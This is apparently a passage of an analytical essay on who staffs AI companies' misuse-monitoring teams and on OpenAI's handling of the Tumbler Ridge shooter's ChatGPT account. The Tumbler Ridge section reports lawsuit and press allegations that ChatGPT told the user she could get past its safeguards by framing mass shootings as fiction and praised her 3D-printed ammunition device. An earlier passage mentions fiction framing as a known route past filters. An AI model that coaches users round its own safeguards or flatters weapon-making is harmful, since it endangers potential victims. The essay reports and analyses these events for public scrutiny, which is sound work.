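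| Technical threat investigator | Programming, tracking bad actors, knowledge of abuse such as influence operations | $230,000–$355,000 |
| Enforcement analyst, nuclear harms | Nuclear degree or experience, trust and safety background, 5+ years | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Enforcement analyst, safety evaluations | Degree in a relevant field or equivalent experience, data analysis | $230,000–$270,000 |
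| Analyst, user well-being | Policy enforcement, with expertise in child safety, exploitation or content classification | $170,000–$200,000 |

The lowest-paid engineer would earn more than the highest-paid analyst of either kind. Some of the difference is due to timing, because the well-being advertisement is at least a year older than the nuclear one. Engineers can also get high salaries elsewhere. Pay is therefore poor evidence of how much Anthropic values each person's judgement. But it affects who applies, and a forensic psychologist with a private practice might not move to San Francisco for the salary in the bottom row.

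### Anthropic's openings in July 2026

In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, including analysts for chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. Other enforcement analyst titles at Anthropic that month included *Child Safety*, *Integrity & Authenticity* and *Access Controls & Identity*. Anthropic wanted practical knowledge of subjects such as biology and explosives, and people who can think like an attacker trying to get past its defences. The work is not coding, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*.

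Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* role requires both a degree or experience in a nuclear field and a background in trust and safety, a combination few people are likely to have. The analyst investigates conversations, runs the monitoring process for nuclear risks, and works with the policy, threat intelligence, data science and engineering teams. The job also involves seeing disturbing material and being on call.

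Anthropic's advertisement for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) offers the same pay as the nuclear job but shows more clearly that the work involves judging intent. The analyst will read real conversations and make "fast, well-reasoned calls" about whether a user's activity is "benign research or a credible attempt at harm". Anthropic wants someone who understands chemical and explosive threats to make these judgements.

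Hiring chemists is reasonable for monitoring chemical weapons misuse, because a chemist can clear many harmless users whom a criminologist would keep under suspicion. However, if a user asks about explosives after weeks of complaining about his former manager, a chemist could judge how dangerous his recipe is but might not know which of his other remarks matter.

Anthropic also advertised for a *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* on a team responsible for safety systems and policy on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. None of the jobs listed above specifically covers an angry person planning to attack someone he knows, though another July opening or existing staff may. The company's advertised specialisms are mostly in the kinds of harm where technical knowledge is most useful and the case for a social scientist is weakest.

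### Experience counts for more than the degree

The advertisements for a threat investigator and a well-being analyst both require at least a bachelor's degree "in a related field or equivalent experience", without naming psychology, criminology, sociology or any other discipline. A criminologist would also need to know how to search a database and have a record of catching people who abuse online services, while a former fraud investigator with the same record could qualify without having studied criminology. When Anthropic does name a subject, as it does for engineers and nuclear analysts, it is a technical one.

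Jacob Klein leads threat intelligence at Anthropic. According to RSA Conference's profile *Jacob Klein*, he worked on threat intelligence at Google, where he designed the company's approach to countering violent extremism, and then built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. His team at Anthropic investigates real misuse and looks for new ways to evade the company's safeguards, so its members can test a method they have just seen a fraudster use.

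Klein's biography doesn't include what he studied. Without that information, it is hard to count social scientists from job titles, because a "threat investigator" may have a doctorate in political science or a degree in computing. People who work on extremism or foreign propaganda often studied politics, history or languages, so monitoring teams may employ more social scientists than their job advertisements suggest.

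The evidence also gives little reason to fault Anthropic's preference for experience. The threat assessors who asked better questions than students and the public had worked in their field for almost 13 years on average, so their advantage could have come from their work as easily as from their education. But police officers, customs officials and others whose jobs involve being lied to were no better than anyone else at detecting lies. Years in a job seem to help most when the job teaches people what to look up, and a requirement for years of experience alone doesn't separate applicants who had that kind of job from those who didn't.

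Experience moderating social platforms is only partly useful for monitoring AI systems. When someone publicly posts a threat on a social network, people who see it can report it, and a moderator decides whether it breaks a rule. Usually only the user sees a chat with an AI system, and the user may not have broken any rule yet. A moderator who has spent years removing fake accounts will probably recognise a fake dating agency on ChatGPT, but may have had little practice judging whether a lonely man's private messages show that he is planning harm.

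Anthropic's job advertisements don't show what OpenAI or Google asks for. Google runs large social and video services as well as a chatbot, so it could move experienced moderators and investigators between them without advertising a job.

### What a team has instructions to look for

Even well-qualified investigators may miss a problem outside their job. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) describes people who had long conversations with ChatGPT and became deluded or suicidal. OpenAI didn't see how many such conversations there were because it wasn't yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material.

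These users were mostly in danger themselves and weren't misusing the model, but a monitoring team could overlook planned violence in the same way. A psychologist on the investigations team might have suggested searching for distress, or she might have spent her time on romance scams because they were the team's job. Someone had to decide that distress was worth looking for, pay for a tool to find it and assign the resulting cases to somebody.

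According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, OpenAI hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025 and sped up its tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. It also began to suggest breaks during long conversations, months after someone had recommended them. A psychiatrist is a physician, not a social scientist, but the delay matters for either profession because advice about a product has little effect until someone with control over the product accepts it.

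In 2019 OpenAI planned to hire social scientists to run experiments on debate, so that plan isn't evidence that its monitoring team ever had any. By 2026 behavioural experts were helping the company with its hardest cases of possible violence, but they join near the end of the process and can judge only the cases that software and general reviewers have passed on.

### Staff, contractors, advisers and testers

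Permanent staff have the most ways to influence monitoring. An analyst who keeps seeing harmless thriller writers in the review queue can complain to the engineers the same week, suggest a change to the policy and check later whether the change worked. Outsiders usually have a narrower task, even when they know more about the subject.

AI companies have often used contractors to read harmful material. Gizmodo, summarising an investigation by Time, describes Kenyan workers who read and labelled graphic descriptions of murder, torture and child sexual abuse to help OpenAI train a filter for ChatGPT. Many earned less than $2 an hour. A full-time worker on $2 an hour would earn about $4,000 a year, and Anthropic's nuclear analyst earns at least 60 times as much. The two jobs are in different countries and several years apart, and labelling an obvious murder is easier than judging a nuclear question.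 But filters are trained on labels, so the lower-paid worker's mistakes may affect far more users than the analyst's.

The workers who labelled the data couldn't choose the categories. If the company's instructions treated every insult in a dialect as hateful, a careful worker would repeat that mistake thousands of times. A linguist could correct it by rewriting the instructions. Similarly, telling annotators which dialect a tweet was in made them less likely to call it offensive.

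OpenAI still employs contractors to read chats. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reported in September that those on a programme called Project Lily review real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes with summaries of what the chatbot remembers about the user. They do this to improve the model and aren't part of the monitoring team, although they read the same kind of material. They don't see usernames, so a contractor who came across the man's questions about the car park couldn't look up his other account or ban him. At most, the contractor could pass the conversation to someone at OpenAI who could identify him.

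Outside advisers can have more influence if they help build a tool. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the Department of Energy's laboratories to develop a classifier for conversations about nuclear technology. It distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, and Anthropic now runs it on Claude's traffic. The government specialists' knowledge of which questions matter affects what the classifier flags, so they don't have to read each conversation.

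The psychiatrists and psychologists who advised OpenAI on its safety summaries similarly influenced what ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next. A company could ask threat assessors to help design a classifier for planned violence in the same way. Their task would be much harder than that of the nuclear specialists, who could tell from the science which questions were dangerous, because threat assessors would have to guess how often harmless people ask when a car park empties.

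Most advisers have a smaller role. Anthropic consults outside experts on how attackers might behave, on red teaming and on whether its models follow particular policies. It also pays bug bounties to people who find weaknesses in its classifiers. A tester may discover that framing a request as fiction gets it past a filter and never learn whether Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic's overview of this work mentions "external subject matter experts" but doesn't list their disciplines, so readers can't tell whether any were criminologists. Even a list of names wouldn't show whether the company took their advice.

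### Less than a minute for each case

Sarah, a former member of the OpenAI group that the Pulitzer Center describes, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. The descriptions of OpenAI's reviewers as a small or "tiny" team omit how many people review cases and how many cases arrive, so readers can't work out the reviewers' workload from them.

An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and the program described earlier flags about 1,009 people in every million each month, or 100,900 cases. Ten reviewers who each work 150 hours a month would have about 54 seconds per case. Even a criminologist couldn't read five weeks of complaints in that time. If each case took ten minutes, the company would need about 112 reviewers.

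The company could also reduce the number of cases. Suppose a social scientist who knew what ordinary angry people say helped the engineers cut false flags from 0.1% of harmless users to 0.02%, while the program still caught 90% of the dangerous ones. About 20,900 cases would remain, and the same ten reviewers would have a little over four minutes for each. On these figures, the expert would help the team more by improving the program than by joining the reviewers, which would add about five seconds per case. This assumes that the expert's advice works, which the company would have to check against cases with known outcomes.

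Published results are a poor substitute for workload figures. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began public reporting, and late 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. That is roughly two a month, but how good that rate is depends on how many investigators were working. The count also leaves out any networks they didn't find.

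The EU's Digital Services Act requires more from the largest social platforms. Online platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large must report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and what qualifications and training they have. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers only ChatGPT's search feature, under two articles of the Act that apply to a wider range of companies. Those articles cover topics such as automated moderation and training for moderators, but don't require a company to report its moderators' numbers or qualifications.

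Even the fuller rules would not settle all of premise 6. A platform can comply with a general statement about its moderators' qualifications, and knowing a moderator's degree doesn't tell us who listens to that moderator. But a count of moderators by language would at least show whether a company had anyone who could read threats in Polish or Thai without translation software.

### Discipline, numbers or authority

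The evidence of a staff shortage at OpenAI is fairly good, though it depends on two short descriptions. Anthropic's 32 openings could mean that it was short of staff or simply that it was growing.

A shortage of social science is harder to establish. Anthropic's job advertisements show more demand for technical knowledge and experience catching abusers than for social science, but they don't exclude social scientists, and some of the people it hired may be social scientists. The gap is most plausible for planned violence, where the relevant knowledge comes from forensic psychology and OpenAI's experts see only the hardest cases. For fraud and influence campaigns, a company can get much of the expertise it needs from former investigators.

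Even a team that has the right people and notices the right user may lack the authority to act. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that in June 2025 about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence. Some of them saw warning signs, but management decided against telling the police. Adding someone with a degree in criminology might have produced a better argument, but management would still have had to agree.

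Companies can give reviewers ways to object. Anthropic, for example, has an emergency system for employees to report possible harmful uses, and it protects their confidentiality. This helps an analyst get a manager's attention but doesn't give her the power to refer a case to the police. Outsiders would need to know who makes that decision, how often they overrule reviewers, and whether a behavioural expert saw the case first. OpenAI's count of police referrals doesn't show any of this, because it leaves out cases where a reviewer wanted to call the police and a manager refused.

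## The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI managers reportedly refused to let staff call the police about a user who later killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The case is the best-documented test of premise 7, that better judgement would lead to action. OpenAI, journalists and the survivors' lawyers agree on the outline of events but not on who made the decision or why.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

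OpenAI's fullest account of the case is a letter that its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026 (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

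The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then passed the account to the police.

The shooting took place on 10 February 2026. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

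### What newspapers reported and lawsuits allege

O'Leary did not mention that about a dozen employees had disagreed over whether to call the police, which the press had reported the week before. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, add that the software had flagged the shooter's conversations several times that June.

Mother Jones published parts of her conversations in the autumn. According to CP24's summary, ChatGPT suggested that she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, and it praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. The second of these articles relied on unnamed sources.

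The lawsuits make more serious claims. Relatives and victims filed seven in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school filed more on 2 September. The main new allegation, described by NPR reporter Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, is that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the company's global affairs team overruled them. That team, led by Chris Lehane, handles public relations and politics. One complaint says "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision, meaning that the plaintiffs believe this but don't claim to know it first-hand.

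Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. The table compares the two sides' positions.

| Question | OpenAI | The lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| What did the June chats show? | No credible and imminent planning | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
| Who decided against calling the police? | Not Lehane, and the investigators don't report to him | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
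| Did the company's image affect the decision? | No | Yes, more than the risk to lives |
| How did she get back onto ChatGPT? | She got past a system meant to catch returning users | She followed OpenAI's own instructions for opening a new account |
| How did ChatGPT treat her? | It refused her more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times | It aided and abetted the shooting |

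In the statements that Bond and Claims Journal (2026) quote, Kwon neither denied that investigators had recommended a referral nor said who turned it down. Futurism reports that OpenAI has defended the decision by saying that its leaders, unlike its worried safety staff, did not see an imminent threat. The disagreement between staff and leaders therefore seems fairly well established, but the alleged motive doesn't.

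### Where the lawsuits stand

British Columbia, the province where the shooting happened, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September. It is seeking money for its recovery costs, including rebuilding the school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) notes that the province's claims about OpenAI's staff draw on whistleblowers and the Wall Street Journal. The claims that repeat the newspaper's reporting don't independently confirm it.

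The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI argued that any case should be heard in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits for a different reason, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's argument that it lacks the "special duty" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

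Four days earlier, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had refused OpenAI's request to keep the chats secret. She ordered that complaints and briefs quoting them be released on 8 December, with the weapons instructions and third parties' names removed. The parties still have to settle what happens to the complete logs. Until those are public, outsiders know the conversations mostly through selected excerpts. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, but its own count of refusals is also selective.

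### Detection

The software flagged the account in June 2025 and people who saw the flag took it seriously, which contradicts the claim that automated defences couldn't detect anything wrong. A social scientist might have helped OpenAI notice the user sooner, but the public record doesn't show whether her earlier messages would have justified a flag.

OpenAI failed to detect the second account. Recognising that a new account belongs to a banned user is mostly an engineering problem. If the lawsuits are right that OpenAI told banned users how to return, the failure was also a policy problem. OpenAI had built a system to catch banned users who return, so it already knew what a criminologist could have warned it about, that a determined person would come back.

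A forensic psychologist might have been more useful in deciding what the software should look for on every account. OpenAI cites the 1,800 refusals to show that ChatGPT behaved well. The refusals also suggest that she was persistent, and a monitor could count them even if she worded each request innocently. Counting refusals alone would flag many novelists, though, and OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many of hers concerned violence. Corley's ruling describes a user who called herself a minor struggling with her mental health. Someone who studies violence could advise on whether such distress, combined with repeated requests about shootings, should prompt a review.

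### Interpretation

One complaint describes the staff who wanted to call the police as "trained threat-assessment professionals". If that is accurate, people with the right training reached the right conclusion and the company still didn't act. But the plaintiffs have a reason to emphasise the staff's expertise, because it makes the company look worse for overruling the staff.

O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that mental health and behavioural experts "now" help with difficult cases, which suggests they weren't helping in June 2025. Both accounts could be true, since a threat-assessment professional may be a former detective or intelligence analyst. We don't know the backgrounds of the dozen or so employees, so we can't tell whether the discussion lacked a psychologist.

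An expert might have narrowed the disagreement by asking what information was missing, as the threat assessors did in the study by Geurts and colleagues. The obvious questions here were whether she could get a gun and whether anyone was treating her. Giansante notes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that the authorities have been investigating her access to weapons at home and the mental health support available. A reviewer could not have learned much about either from a chat log, but local police could have asked. A threat assessor's best advice might have been to refer the case to the police because the chats left these questions open.

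### The threshold

The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been correct in June 2025 that nothing was imminent. The reviewers could have understood her correctly, applied the rule properly and still not called the police. A person may take months to move from a grievance to an attack, and a rule that requires imminent planning excludes most of that time.

Social scientists would have had the best chance of changing the result here if OpenAI had consulted them before the case arose. O'Leary says that mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts later helped to revise the criteria. OpenAI made them more flexible because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

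That is the best evidence in this case for premise 7, because expert advice seems to have changed what the company would do. But when OpenAI judged the account, it already knew the owner had killed eight people, and ministers were demanding changes. Police officers also took part, so they may have contributed as much to the improvement as the psychologists did. Outsiders would learn more if someone applied the old and new criteria to a batch of past cases without knowing how they ended.

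The new rule is also puzzling because it still requires imminence. In June 2025 OpenAI looked for credible and imminent planning, and it now looks for an "imminent and credible risk". An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so the new rule covers this account only if reviewers interpret the word loosely. Two reviewers could easily interpret it differently. OpenAI could reduce this inconsistency by publishing a few invented cases with the decision it would make in each.

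### The decision

If the lawsuits are right that executives overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, they would have overruled a psychologist on the investigations team too. If, as OpenAI says, its leaders thought the evidence fell short, an expert might have changed their minds by explaining that attackers often don't tell anyone when and where they plan to attack.

An expert's authority would have mattered at least as much as her training. OpenAI could let a behavioural expert refer a case to the police on her own, or require executives to explain in writing why they rejected her advice. If she could refer cases alone, an overcautious expert could send the police to many harmless users. Requiring written reasons would slow urgent cases slightly, but would leave a record to check against what happened later.

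Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April post on community safety explains what happens when the experts and the executives disagree.

### After the ban

A ban stops a person from using an account, but it also prevents the company from seeing what she does next. A threat assessor would probably have asked who would monitor her after the ban. Police, a school or her family could have done so, but none of them had OpenAI's information. Closing the account without telling anyone cut off the company's best source of evidence and left the possible danger unchanged.

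The second account gave OpenAI another chance, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. In its December motion, OpenAI says she complained about ChatGPT's updates in the autumn of 2025 and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. In the months before the attack, another company may have had more of her messages than OpenAI did.

OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when its policy changes took effect. O'Leary wrote in late February that the company had consulted the experts "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, the company's records already included a banned account that would have met them. OpenAI told the police about that account only after the shooting. Rechecking old cases when the criteria change doesn't require expertise in violence, but someone has to be assigned to do it.

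A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The police would have had about eight months to visit her and find out about any guns in the house, but they might have left after deciding that she had committed no crime. Premise 7 requires only that better judgement would lead the company to act, which can be correct even if it saves no one.

### What changed afterwards

In the letter, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, so that referrals would reach the right people quickly. O'Leary also promised better detection of banned users who return and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence. Only the thresholds depend on social science, and only to some extent, because somebody has to estimate how often harmless people write the same things as violent ones.

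OpenAI said that its more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries' police received them, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to an arrest. Without a figure for an earlier quarter, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new criteria increased the number.

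The figure has no error rate either. If the referrals were only as accurate as the ordinary reviewer's decisions in the earlier base-rate example, about 25 of 200 users would have been dangerous and 175 harmless. The real share of dangerous users could be much higher, because OpenAI investigates further before it calls the police. OpenAI could ask police forces what they found, although some would refuse to answer. Even with answers, a visit that prevented an attack may look the same afterwards as a visit to someone harmless.

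OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for data, but it does not list referrals over violence. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing false alarms or referrals by country. Cases that experts wanted to refer but managers rejected would be especially useful for testing premise 7.

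### An arrest in Brazil

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim about disrupting plots. One was about cyberstalking in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

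The Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. Its main example of a successful referral therefore isn't one of the 200.

His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, that is a serious omission. A man who types something terrible may be answering a question, continuing a story that the chatbot began, or responding to encouragement. The replies could also make him look worse, for instance if ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to stop. A psychologist or a good detective would want to read them before giving an opinion.

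The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a man spent almost two months in custody because of what he wrote to a chatbot. OpenAI used the case as evidence of success while he was still denying the charge. The case shows that a referral can lead to action far from the company's offices, but not yet that the company's judgement was right.

### Who should set the rule

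All these changes are voluntary. Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report some dangerous patients. AI companies have no comparable duty, so they set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to NPR that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them.

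Canadian ministers were unimpressed when they met OpenAI that February. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly. A legal duty to report would strengthen the position of any employee who wanted to call the police, whatever her training, because refusing her could break the law. But a law that punished companies only for staying silent would encourage them to report every doubtful case. Police would receive many more weak referrals and visit more harmless people.

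### The chats that led to nothing

When employees read the June messages, they didn't have the hindsight that now makes the warning look obvious, and they had presumably read many other violent conversations. Suppose they had argued over 100 accounts that year and only this user attacked anyone. The chance that a user whose account they argued over would attack someone would then have been 1%. If they had argued over only two accounts, the chance would have been 50%, and failing to call the police would be much harder to defend.

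Similar chats that led to nothing are not public, so outsiders can't tell which figure is more accurate. They also can't tell whether the employees who were right about Van Rootselaar were good judges of danger or wanted to report nearly everyone. Outsiders can't judge OpenAI's leaders either, since they may have been right to reject many other referrals.

In March 2026 Solomon asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). If OpenAI recorded what each reviewer recommended before anyone checked the outcome, such a review could show how often psychologists, investigators and executives disagreed, and who was right more often. It would also mean reopening the private conversations of many people who had done nothing.
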